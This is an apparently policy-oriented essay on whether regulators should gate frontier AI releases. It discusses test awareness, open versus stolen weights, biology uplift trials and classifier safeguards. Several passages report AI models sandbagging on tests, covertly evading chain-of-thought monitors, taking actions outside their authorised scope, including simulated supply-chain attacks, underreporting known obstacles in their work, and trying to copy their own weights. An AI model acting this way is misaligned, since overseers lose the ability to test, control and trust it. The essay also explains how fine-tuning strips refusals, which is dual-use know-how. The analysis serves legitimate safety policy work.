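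The arithmetic matters more when reviewers want to know how a model will behave than when they want to know what it can do. A tester who sees a model write one working attack on a well-protected system knows that it has the ability, however rarely it would do this unprompted. A reviewer who refuses to release a model because of its abilities does not have to estimate the rate of rare misbehaviour, but does have to be sure that the model was trying during testing.

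### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or may deliberately perform badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI says that newer models are better at spotting artificial data, inconsistent responses from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to test them, so a test that looked realistic to older models may be obvious to newer ones.

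OpenAI checks for sandbagging partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform in tests without getting caught, it succeeded. Astra was also better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. The AI publication Transformer quotes OpenAI as concluding that if a model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". These results came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so they don't show that Astra tends to do this without being told, though OpenAI might not know if it did.

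The problem seems to be growing. thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He suspects that it underperformed on the biology tests because it recognised that it was being tested. That would explain why testers reached such different conclusions, but so would differences between their tests.

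Safety tests of the same model can give very different results. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same two models in simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra carried out an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. A reviewer who had only OpenAI's result would think Astra much safer than Sol, but the institute's result alone would suggest the opposite.

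The institute did not use OpenAI's standard safeguards in those runs, and it noted that awareness of the simulation might have influenced the model. In some cases Astra reasoned that an action was outside its permitted scope but took it anyway because it considered the action harmless. A model that knows its targets are simulated might well reason like that, so recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is.

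OpenAI found something similar in a separate study. Models that often reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor them respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that scored better on the test also tended to do better in real use, so OpenAI concludes that the test is still useful for comparing them.

That helps a developer choose between two versions of its own model. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, failed partly because it did worse than a model already on sale. But a public reviewer has to judge whether a model is safe enough, which a ranking cannot show. A reviewer who accepted any model that matched its predecessor would also not notice if the tests gradually became less reliable. thezvi argues that if tests become more misleading with each generation, a model with the same scores as the last one is probably worse.

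Developers can make tests harder for models to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can still recognise these simulations if it notices that a simulated tool isn't responding as the real one would.

### Changes after the review

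OpenAI released dots 26 days after GPT-6 Astra. Dots use the same underlying model but run all the time, which lets them do things the model can't do when it answers one question at a time. A reviewer who approved Astra in August as a chatbot and coding agent would have had no reason to examine those abilities.

Customers change models too. The Centre for Future Generations notes that researchers have removed the safety training from language models by training them further on a few harmful examples, for as little as 200 dollars. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have found that connecting a model to supporting software and tools can introduce dangerous abilities such as deception and offensive hacking.

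The evidence can also change. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, because it had set up the original test wrongly. On the same day, it published Astra's results on updated versions of some alignment tests. Anyone who approved the model on launch day would have relied on figures that OpenAI revised within three weeks.

One remedy is to require another review whenever something important changes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines a scheme in which a regulator could respond to worrying test results by asking for more tests, more safeguards or further training before authorising deployment. A legislature could extend the same powers to updates, but someone would have to decide which updates are important enough to review. If every change needs approval, a developer cannot quickly fix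 a newly discovered weakness, but if the developer decides, the regulator sees only the updates the developer considers important.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can review what other people do to their copies, so reviewers have to allow for those changes before release. This means testing the model after removing its refusals, giving it tools, and training it further on specialist material. Such a review is more demanding than one for a hosted model, but reviewers have a clearer question to answer, namely what a competent person could eventually make the model do.

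### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

People who want a release gate often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Carpenter, a historian of the agency, and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires tests before an activity and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. They stress that the tests and the veto support each other. A company follows the testing rules because it cannot sell the drug without good results.

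The system works for drugs partly because the product is clearly defined. A molecule is the same in every patient, so the experiences of thousands of people are evidence about the same product. With AI, it is unclear when a modified model becomes a new product, or whether a close copy of an approved model needs its own approval. The company that deploys a model may not be the one that trained it, and may lack the inside information needed to test it properly. Reports of trouble from one deployment may reveal little about another.

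Drug regulators also know most of the ways a drug can hurt people. Researchers have spent decades measuring liver damage, for example, and trials are large enough to estimate how often it occurs. AI regulators can list possible harms but cannot assign probabilities to them, a situation economists call Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter and Ezell think the position may be even worse, because there may be harms nobody has imagined. They compare expert attempts to provoke harmful behaviour in AI models with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis. Those tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

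Drug regulators can also see the work they regulate. Companies register their trials, and the involvement of insurers and doctors makes it difficult to sell an unapproved drug in secret. AI developers can build models without announcing them, although the largest training runs need so much computing power that data-centre operators may notice. Banking relies on supervision rather than product approval, and US agencies employed more than 60,000 examiners in 2022. Carpenter and Ezell found no comparable oversight of AI developers.

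They leave open the possibility that approval could work for AI, because the history of drug law suggests to them that a veto can develop out of lighter rules. In 1906, US law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block them in advance, although vaccines had had something like a gate since 1902. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove that a drug works came in 1962, after advances in pharmacology and statistics and several public crises. AI regulators could similarly use rules on registration, reporting and incidents to learn which models to cover and what to measure.

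In some areas of medicine, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs on the basis of stand-in measures, such as whether a tumour grows, which researchers can observe sooner than whether patients live longer. Tests for dangerous AI abilities are also stand-ins, in this case for catastrophes. Researchers can eventually check whether slower tumour growth means longer life, but they have no record of AI catastrophes against which to check the tests. Carpenter and Ezell regard the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk as perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval.

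They also see a problem with learning gradually, because the most severe harms may create conditions that are hard to escape. If an AI harm is frequent and repairable, regulators can begin with reporting rules and add a veto once they know how to use it. If it is sudden and permanent, they may need the veto before they have had much practice. The FDA became good at its job through that kind of practice, so regulators who adopt a veto early will more often block safe systems and approve dangerous ones.

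### The reviewer would refuse

OpenAI refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra on the eve of its annual developer conference, though it had planned to sell the model within weeks. If a company with money at stake can refuse a release, a public reviewer with none should find it easier. Carpenter and Ezell also expect a regulator to set a stricter standard than the company would, and note that a company with more products on the way has good reason to keep good relations with the regulator.

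GPT-6.1 Astra was a fairly easy model to refuse, though, because OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market. GPT-6 Astra was a harder decision, and OpenAI released it despite concluding that it had reached the Critical level and was harder to monitor than its predecessor. The arguments for release included stronger safeguards and better results on alignment tests. A public official would have seen the same mixed evidence and faced customers who wanted the product.

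The standard for release may also shift. According to thezvi, OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported poorly on its work. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but outsiders cannot easily check this without published results for GPT-6.1 Astra.

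A reviewer reluctant to refuse a product may approve it on conditions instead, and the FDA's experience with conditions is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had promised 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had completed 26.

Legislators can make it easier to refuse a release by writing down in advance which results will block it. An official who refuses is then applying a rule and does not have to defend a personal judgement. This doesn't help if the reviewer misreads the evidence, but it reduces the pressure to approve a model that has plainly failed.

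### The delay costs less than the harm

GPT-6.1 Astra also gives some idea of how long refusing a release delays customers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. That was 50 days after OpenAI announced that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The shelved version was due in October, so customers waited between 17 and 47 days longer for an update, and they could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

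A reviewer can also refuse part of a release. When OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers, everyone else still got the rest of the model. The loss fell mainly on people who would have used those abilities to defend their own systems. They are a small group, but their work makes other people safer, so the loss extends beyond them.

A company that decides not to release its own model can start on a replacement the same day. A public agency may take much longer to decide, and voters are more likely to blame it for a disaster it allowed than for a useful product it held back. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart. At that pace, a developer would replace a model twice before a six-month review finished. A deadline would help only partly, because the main cost of approval for companies is the testing that comes before the decision, according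 to Carpenter and Ezell. Frontier developers already do some of this testing, so the extra cost should be smaller for them than for a new entrant.

Carpenter and Ezell expect countries with looser rules to attract some AI laboratories, which would make a delay elsewhere less useful. They think international agreement matters more for AI than for medicines. They also point to a case in which competition between regulators led to stricter rules. European countries used to approve drugs on easier terms than the United States, but over time Europe moved towards the American standard.

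Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on the other premises. Let *p* be the chance that a model is dangerous, *d* the chance that the review finds the danger, *r* the chance that the reviewer then refuses, *L* the loss from a catastrophe and *C* the cost of the review and delay. If refusal would prevent the loss, the gate is worth having when

*p* × *d* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Suppose that one model in 1,000 is dangerous, the tests catch half of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer refuses four out of five of those. The gate then prevents 0.04 per cent of the possible loss, so it is worthwhile only if *L* is more than 2,500 times *C*. If reviewing and delaying a model costs 100 million pounds, the catastrophe must cost more than 250 billion pounds. A severe pandemic could easily cost more than that, but a large theft of customer data would not. The figures are invented, but they show why the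 argument is much better for a few extreme harms than for harm in general.

### Which releases the argument fits

| Premise | Published weights | Public hosted access | Hosted access for a few vetted customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some model could enable a catastrophe | Holds, and users can remove the refusals | Holds if safeguards fail | Holds, but fewer people could misuse the model |
| Nobody can undo it after release | Holds | Holds only for harm done before withdrawal | Mostly fails |
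| A review can find the danger | Partly, if reviewers test altered versions | Partly, but reviewers miss rare failures and later changes | Partly, but early use supplies more evidence |
| The reviewer would refuse | Uncertain | Uncertain, though OpenAI has refused once | Uncertain, though refusal matters less |
| Delay costs less than the harm | Often, because hosted access can continue | Only for severe harms | Rarely |

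The argument works best for published weights. Their release is permanent, and the developer can offer hosted access during the review, so the public loses only the extra benefits of having the weights, such as cheaper use and independent research. But the tests are imperfect. This weakens the case for a gate, but it also gives reviewers reason to refuse more models, because they might miss a danger and nobody could correct the mistake. They could end up refusing every highly capable model, including many that would have been harmless, and people who rely on open models would then lose much more than they would from a short delay.

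For public hosted access, the case for a release gate depends on how quickly a catastrophe could follow release. If within the first week a user could obtain the means to cause irreversible harm, a review before release is worthwhile even if it catches only some dangers. If harm would build up over months, the developer can learn more from real use than a reviewer could from tests, provided that someone monitors that use and the developer acts on what they find.

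A public veto adds little when only a few vetted customers have access, because the developer knows who they are and can cut them off. How they use the model is also useful evidence for a later decision on wider release, though it reveals little about deliberate misuse.

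## Published and stolen model weights

A developer can publish a closed model at any time but can never make it closed again. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call this asymmetry one of the defining features of the risk in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. Z.AI's agreement is more convincing because strict limits on publication would hurt the company.

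### Why nobody can recall published weights

A skilled team can remove a model's refusals and publish the altered version, which people with no technical skill can then download and run. The largest models need expensive computers, and Tse and colleagues say this leaves most of the risk at the frontier with well-funded groups. But that protection may not last long. *Open-weight models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

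Further training can remove a model's refusals, and people can weaken them by accident while adapting a model to harmless work. Tse and colleagues report that further training also often defeats methods of making a model forget dangerous knowledge. They think the most durable defence is to keep hazardous material out of the training data, because nobody can restore an ability that the model never learned. Even then, a user can supply the missing documents later.

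Developers also can't see how people use a downloaded model, because requests never leave the user's machine. With a hosted model, they may notice that one account keeps asking about pathogens. According to the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace*, models that run on local hardware have made it impossible to detect their misuse for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This goes a little too far, since a supplier of materials may still become suspicious, but that warning wouldn't come from monitoring the model.

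Flaws are also harder to fix. The developer of a hosted model can correct a flaw for every user at once, but people who have downloaded a model must choose to install the correction, and those who want to exploit the flaw won't.

### What oversight can do after publication

People usually get published models from hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. A platform can remove a dangerous model, check the identity of people who want to download it, and look for altered versions. Tse and colleagues regard these platforms, and the companies that build services on published models, as the main remaining points of control. Removing a model helps most in the first hours, before many people have a copy. But people often upload altered versions without the original restrictions on use, and a platform cannot control copies that people have already downloaded.

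Researchers can also mark a model's weights so that later copies can be recognised, or work out which original model an altered version came from. Someone determined can defeat both methods. Where the methods work, they help investigators find out, after an attack, who was responsible.

Governments can test published models and warn the people who may have to defend against them. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026, and concluded that it probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same model for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Security teams at hospitals and electricity companies can use findings like these to learn which attacks to expect.

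All of these measures fall short of withdrawal, because removing a published model from a platform affects only people who don't yet have a copy. AISI says a developer's options for controlling access and withdrawing the model are "lost permanently" on release. If new evidence shows that a published model is unacceptably dangerous, Tse and colleagues can only advise platforms, governments and defenders to respond as best they can. Even a supervisor with complete access to the developer's offices could not undo the release, though they could stop the company's next one.

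Even lighter forms of oversight do not always cover published models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly does not yet cover open ones.

### Testing for the worst case before publication

Developers used to judge open models mainly by how often they refused unsafe requests, although users can remove the refusals. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the larger model dangerous.

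*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. The researchers gave gpt-oss extra training with OpenAI's best methods. One round of training brought its refusal rate close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

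The biology version improved considerably, partly because it no longer refused. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" level of biological capability, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and lower on the other internal biology tests. It remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In outside tests with SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open R1 model with a browser.

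Extra training barely improved the hacking version. In simulated networks where a model had to chain many steps, every model scored zero without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time and tools poorly, that training on hacking exercises did not fix. An attacker could still make up for these weaknesses by trying many times. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level exercises. Someone searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but on a live system they would probably attract attention.

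OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI based its decision to publish the weights on two questions. The first was whether an attacker could train the model up to the High level. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not brought it to that level. The second was whether publication would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. On most tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss.

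This review was much more demanding than counting refusals, and a public gate could reasonably require it. The result is less certain than the two answers suggest. Wallace and colleagues gave no extra training to the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those models and overstated gpt-oss's advance over them. But their training data were limited and their tools simple, so a real attacker might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. Their tests were mostly harmless stand-ins for the steps of making a weapon.

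A worst-case study measures what people can do with the methods known at the time, but the weights remain available when someone invents better methods. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, worries that new techniques might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. A reviewer should therefore refuse models that come close to the danger level as well as those that reach it, though nobody knows how wide the margin should be.

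The second of OpenAI's questions also has a weakness, which Wallace and colleagues point out. A developer that compares its model only with the best public one can always argue that it adds little. If each release may be 2 points better than the last on some test of dangerous ability, then after ten releases the public has a model 20 points better, and no reviewer has had reason to object to any of them. A release gate therefore needs an absolute limit on dangerous ability as well as a comparison with public models.

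In the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for developers to test a model for worst-case misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining it for harm. They describe careful filtering of the training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove. They also want better ways to trace harmful models, and they want society to prepare for misuse, because nobody can rely on prevention once weights are public.

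Removing only about half of the biology-related material from training data may be too weak a filter, though. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, yet the model did as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such cut. In contrast, Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data strongly resisted later attempts to teach them dangerous material.

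Tse and colleagues go further than the Singapore Consensus in linking tests to release decisions. They consider worst-case tests under hostile retraining necessary, say that auditors need full access to the weights, and would set a lower limit on dangerous ability for published models than for hosted ones. Under their proposal, a developer may publish a model if even its altered versions pose a broadly acceptable risk. If the risk is tolerable only with precautions, the developer should release the model in stages or to approved users. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer should suspend the release.

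GLM-5.3 has been cited as an example of a staged release. According to Z.AI, security partners it had vetted first examined the model in controlled settings, other customers then got hosted access, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is Z.AI's own account of a process it designed and controlled. But it shows that a company can offer hosted access first and still publish the weights, which weakens the argument that a review makes open models impossible.

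### How much time a national gate buys

If a company in another country publishes the weights of a comparable model, a national approval requirement only delays the danger, so its value depends on how far published models lag behind closed ones.

Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best models with published weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The difference was 8 points on its index of general ability, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it estimated the lag at about three months, so the gap has not clearly been closing.

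AISI's figures from July 2026 cover only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older that had not been at the frontier. AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It warns that its simulations had no active defenders, and that the result doesn't predict whether published models will soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Epoch AI's October 2026 study of cyber abilities put GLM-5.3 six to seven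 months behind.

These estimates depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones, which would make a four-month gap closer to eight. The post adds that some companies may run open models badly for their customers, which would make the gap look larger than it is. Bengio and colleagues estimate a gap of 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

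A country acting alone could expect its gate to delay a dangerous ability by months, and sometimes less. Blocking the release of gpt-oss would have achieved very little, because several published models already had similar abilities. By April 2026 Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 140.8 for gpt-oss-120b. The published models near the top of that index come mostly from Chinese companies, so a gate in China would currently hold back more than one in the United States, and gates in both countries would hold back more still.

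Some people compare such an agreement to the control of nuclear weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy, an international agency and military confrontation, and was enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Model weights are files, and once they are public there is no equivalent material to control. Controlling the chips needed to train the largest models is a partial substitute, but only while it takes the largest models to cause catastrophic harm.

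### Using the time

Toner thinks this last condition will fail. She distinguishes rules for the most capable models at any given time from rules for any model with a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack the electricity grid. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but once somebody has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would begin by watching a few enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium. A permanent ban on dangerous open models would similarly require more and more surveillance while becoming less effective.

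Toner therefore suggests treating the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Electricity companies and hospitals could improve their security, and software companies could build the best models into widely used defensive tools. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She stresses that she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these as examples.

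*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines adaptation as reducing the harm that results from a given AI ability spreading to a given extent. It calls adaptation a complement to limits on the spread of AI, which become less feasible as more companies learn to build advanced models and block good uses along with bad ones.

Toner doesn't conclude that delay is pointless. She supports limited efforts to lengthen the buffer, and values the current pattern in which companies keep new frontier models private and open equivalents follow later. A release gate for published weights could serve exactly this purpose. A simple calculation shows when it would be useful. Suppose that defenders need *T* months to prepare for a new ability, that a foreign company will publish an equivalent model *L* months after the domestic developer wants to publish its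 own, and that the expected harm is *e* for every month in which attackers have the model and defenders aren't ready. If the domestic developer publishes at once, the harm is *eT*. If a gate stops it and defenders start work immediately, the harm lasts only *T* − *L* months, or no time at all if they finish first. The gate therefore prevents harm of

*e* × min(*T*, *L*)

With a lag of 5 months and 12 months of preparation, the gate prevents five-twelfths of the harm. If preparation takes 3 months, the gate prevents all the harm. If preparation takes ten years, it prevents about 4 per cent, which may still be worth having if *e* is very large. These figures assume that defenders start preparing when the delay begins. If they wait until the foreign model appears, they are still exposed for the full *T* months, and the gate has only postponed the harm.

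People who doubt Toner's approach say that defenders are slow. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told The Next Web that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", and that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week while a hospital cannot. In October 2026, Epoch AI researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser, which had not yet been delivered to users, into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of about 1,000 dollars each. An attacker who does this needs only the days or weeks between a fix's publication and its delivery. The example also suggests that browser companies can adapt by shortening that interval.

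Published models help defenders too. During the July break-in, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos calls this overstated. A company with sensitive data may prefer a model it can run privately, so a gate that blocked every strong open model would hinder defenders as well as attackers.

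Toner concedes that the buffer might be too short. She doesn't rate our chances highly if several dangerous abilities arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption and political turmoil. This is the best argument for the gate, and it weighs against her conclusion that people should put most of their effort into adapting. When preparation takes longer than the buffer, each extra month prevents harm, and a gate is one of the few ways to gain more months. The argument is weak support for a permanent ban, because the benefit stops growing once somebody else publishes.

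### Theft

A developer cannot recall stolen weights, just as it cannot recall published ones. Fewer people have a stolen model than a published one, unless the thief sells or leaks it. But the stolen model may be well ahead of anything available for download, in which case defenders have no lag to use, and *L* in the calculation above is zero. They may not know that the model exists, so the *T* months of preparation may not start until somebody discovers the theft.

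A release gate does nothing to prevent theft, because the weights are worth stealing from late in training, before release. A gate could slightly increase the risk of theft if outside auditors need full access to the weights, as Tse and colleagues recommend, because more people and machines would handle them. Auditors can reduce that risk by working on the developer's own computers.

Continuing supervision is much better suited to the problem, since supervisors can start work during training. They can find out which employees are able to copy the weights, whether the servers limit how much data can leave, and how quickly the company would notice a large transfer. They can also hire specialists to try to steal the weights. If the specialists succeed, supervisors can require repairs, and those with the necessary power could withhold approval for the next training run until the repairs are made.

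Security is also easier to test than a model's dangerous abilities. A reviewer who asks whether a model could cause a catastrophe has to predict what strangers will do with it. A supervisor can test security by hiring specialists to try to steal the weights. If they succeed, the weights are clearly not secure, but a failed attempt proves less because a foreign intelligence service may have more skill and patience than the specialists.

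A model could steal its own weights. Bengio and colleagues report that, in controlled experiments, some models have tried to copy themselves out of their developers' control. Supervisors who check only security against outsiders would miss this risk, so they also need to examine what the developer's own AI agents are permitted to read, copy and send.

Engineers are working on ways to make stolen models unusable. Tse and colleagues describe methods of encrypting a model so that it runs only after an authorised computer unlocks it. If these methods worked, a developer could in effect withdraw a stolen model, but nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model. Supervisors can meanwhile require developers to report suspected thefts immediately. A company may prefer to keep quiet for fear of losing customers and investors, but any delay gives the people who have to prepare less time.

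## Weapons help from a model its developer can still switch off

A developer that hosts its model can block an answer, close an account or withdraw the model, but it would lose these powers if it published the weights. They help prevent harm from weapons only if the developer can use them before someone has learned enough to cause that harm. How much they help depends partly on how much the model adds to what that person could have learned without it.

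### Uplift for novices and for experts

Uplift is a comparison, so a claim about it means little without a baseline. A chatbot that correctly explains a textbook method gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same method with a search engine in an hour. The baseline also rises as downloadable models improve, so a hosted model of fixed ability gives less uplift each year.

Uplift also depends on the person. A novice lacks practical skill and often doesn't know what to ask, while an expert may lack only one idea or a colleague with a rare speciality. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sets a separate threshold for each kind of help. A model reaches CB-1 (for "chemical and biological") when it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 when it could replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of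 new weapons. A CB-1 model increases the number of people who might make an existing weapon, while a CB-2 model might let a few well-funded groups make a worse one.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Most studies of uplift have asked people to plan or look things up, which is weak evidence of whether they could do the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues put 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, into a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers set the goals and taught safety but gave no instructions for the experiments.

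The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured what the models could contribute if those filters failed.

Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence. Four people in the AI group completed it (5.2 per cent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The trial showed no sign of uplift, but so few people finished that it could have missed a large effect. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

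The participants' partial progress is more informative. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with AI lowering the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubling it, though the estimated probability of some benefit was about 85 per cent.

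The same model estimated a ratio of 1.32 for the core sequence as a whole. Multiplying the internet group's 6.6 per cent success rate by 1.32 gives 8.7 per cent, or about two more successes for every hundred people who try. The extra risk would be small if ten people in the world were trying to make a pathogen this way, but if 10,000 were trying, about 200 more would succeed.

How long this result holds depends partly on why the AI group struggled. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, an error better models should make less often. Lack of hands-on skill may be harder to overcome. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping fell during the study.

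### What Anthropic concluded about its 2026 models

Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026 models, so the evidence on them comes mainly from their developers. In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had CB-1 capabilities but did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. In September it reached the same conclusion about the next version, again with some uncertainty.

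Claude Fable 5, the public version, uses the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else".

MCNAIR's independent assessment of the public evidence on the September model found that most of the case that the model falls short of CB-2 rests on its failures in exercises with human testers. Those exercises may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With so few experts, one who asked better questions might have changed the conclusion.

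Anthropic's findings don't contradict the trial, because the models are about a year newer and Anthropic was asking about people with some technical training or ample resources. But neither source shows how many people could build a weapon with a 2026 model. The trial didn't cover trained teams, and Anthropic's experts judged a model's advice without watching anyone follow it. Anthropic's CB-1 finding, that its own product could help people make weapons, goes against its commercial interest, so it is easier to believe than the finding that the model falls short of CB-2.

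### Blocking, monitoring and banning

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early account of how developers might respond to a dangerous model after release. It proposes that they prepare both for a dangerous model that slipped through its tests and for a safe one that became dangerous once people found new ways to use it. A developer could restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, remove some of its abilities, forbid some uses, or shut it down. The procedure is borrowed from cybersecurity, where a team prepares for incidents, monitors for them, responds, and then repairs the system and learns from the failure. The proposals cover only hosted models.

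Developers have since tried most of this. The main safeguard in Fable 5 is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a request and the model's answer as the model writes it. If a classifier detects dangerous biology, it stops the answer and passes the request to a weaker model. Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and miss dangerous ones. Anthropic therefore sets them to block many requests that are almost certainly harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through.

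At launch, Anthropic made this margin so wide that Fable 5 blocked almost every question about biology. Anthropic says the alternative was to hold the model back from everyone for weeks or months while it refined the filter. The broad block was a kind of release gate for one subject, controlled by the company. In August, two months after launch, Anthropic retrained the filter, which reduced blocked biology requests by about 85 per cent in its own tests. The filter still blocks work on viruses, toxins and the design of molecules. A supervisor could have asked for the test results before the new filter went live.

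Blocked biology requests now go to Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic treats as having CB-1 capabilities. Switching models therefore reduces the help a malicious user can get but does not end it, unless Opus 5's safeguards also stop the request.

Filters judge one conversation at a time. Monitoring looks for patterns across many, and allows the developer to ban accounts. A simple calculation shows why a filter needs that support. Suppose a filter blocks 99 per cent of attempts to get a particular dangerous answer, and that each attempt is independent. A persistent user then has an even chance of success after 69 attempts. Now let *s* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* the chance that a blocked attempt leads the developer to ban the account. The chance that the user gets the answer before the ban is

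*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*)

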